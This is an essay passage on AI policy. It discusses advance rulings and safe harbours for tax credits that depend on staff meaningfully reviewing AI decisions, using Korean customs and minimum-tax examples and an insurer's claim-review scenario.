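Some laws will keep the line because their purpose requires it, but they can still make it more predictable through advance rulings and safe harbours. In an advance ruling, an authority tells a firm how the law will treat the plans it has described. A safe harbour guarantees favourable treatment to anyone who meets a set of simple conditions, and those who don't meet them may still pass the full test.

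Korean customs law shows how rulings can encourage honesty. Importers can apply for an advance ruling on how customs will classify a product. KPMG reports that since January 2026, an importer that brings in goods after applying can get relief from the penalty for misreporting them if it corrects its declaration within two months of the ruling. Without this relief, a firm that suspected it had made a mistake would have a reason not to ask.

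An insurer could similarly ask for a ruling on whether its clerks are meaningfully involved. The ruling might depend on each clerk seeing the evidence before the draft, having five minutes per claim and being able to reject any recommendation. If the insurer later cut the time to two minutes, the ruling would no longer apply. It should probably also expire after two or three years, since a new model could make the drafts harder to check even if the insurer still met these conditions.

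The authority would need people who understand both the software and the work, and tax offices already struggle to find specialists for research claims. Large firms could also afford better applications for rulings. Publishing anonymised rulings would help smaller firms and make it easier to notice if two officials had treated similar systems differently.

South Korea's new minimum tax on multinational companies contains a safe harbour. During a transition period, a company owes no extra tax if it passes any one of three simplified tests, which concern small amounts, its effective tax rate and its excess profit. A safe harbour for an AI credit could require that clerks open every file and catch at least 80% of planted errors. An insurer that missed the target could still try to prove in another way that its clerks were meaningfully involved.

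A safe harbour gives certainty only to firms well inside the line. Firms may also game it, although planted errors are harder to game than minimum times if someone outside the firm chooses the errors.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Supporters of the distinction can reply that none of these rules steers innovation. Advocates of pro-worker AI argue that firms invest too little in AI that creates new tasks for workers. If so, equal taxes would correct only the part of that underinvestment that taxes cause. A hiring credit rewards a firm that has already found a use for more workers, but gives little help to a developer trying to invent new uses.

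This is a good objection to relying on neutral rules alone, but a weaker argument for a tax credit that every firm can claim under a general definition. A government could instead fund particular projects, such as a tool that lets nurses do work they could not do before, and compare the results with its aims before paying for more. Officials would still sometimes misjudge whether a project helped workers, but they could examine one workplace in detail, and a mistake would cost one grant rather than open a loophole for a whole industry.

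The other reply is that having a person who can answer for a decision is valuable even if software is equally accurate. That person can consider circumstances nobody planned for, make an exception, or refuse to apply a rule they consider unjust. A refused borrower may also want someone to take responsibility, which a printed list of reasons cannot do. If a law is meant to protect this, it must include a test of what the person can do, and a neutral rule cannot replace that test.

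But it need not ask the question about every case. Suppose the large insurer handles its 50,000 claims automatically, and 5% of the 5,000 people it refuses ask for a person to reconsider. Giving each of them half an hour would take 125 hours a year, while spending five minutes on every claim would take almost 4,200. The insurer would have time to give those 250 people a proper hearing, with a reviewer who had not seen the software's recommendation. This would help people less if they were too ill, busy or discouraged to ask, so for the most serious decisions a legislature might still want a person involved from the start.
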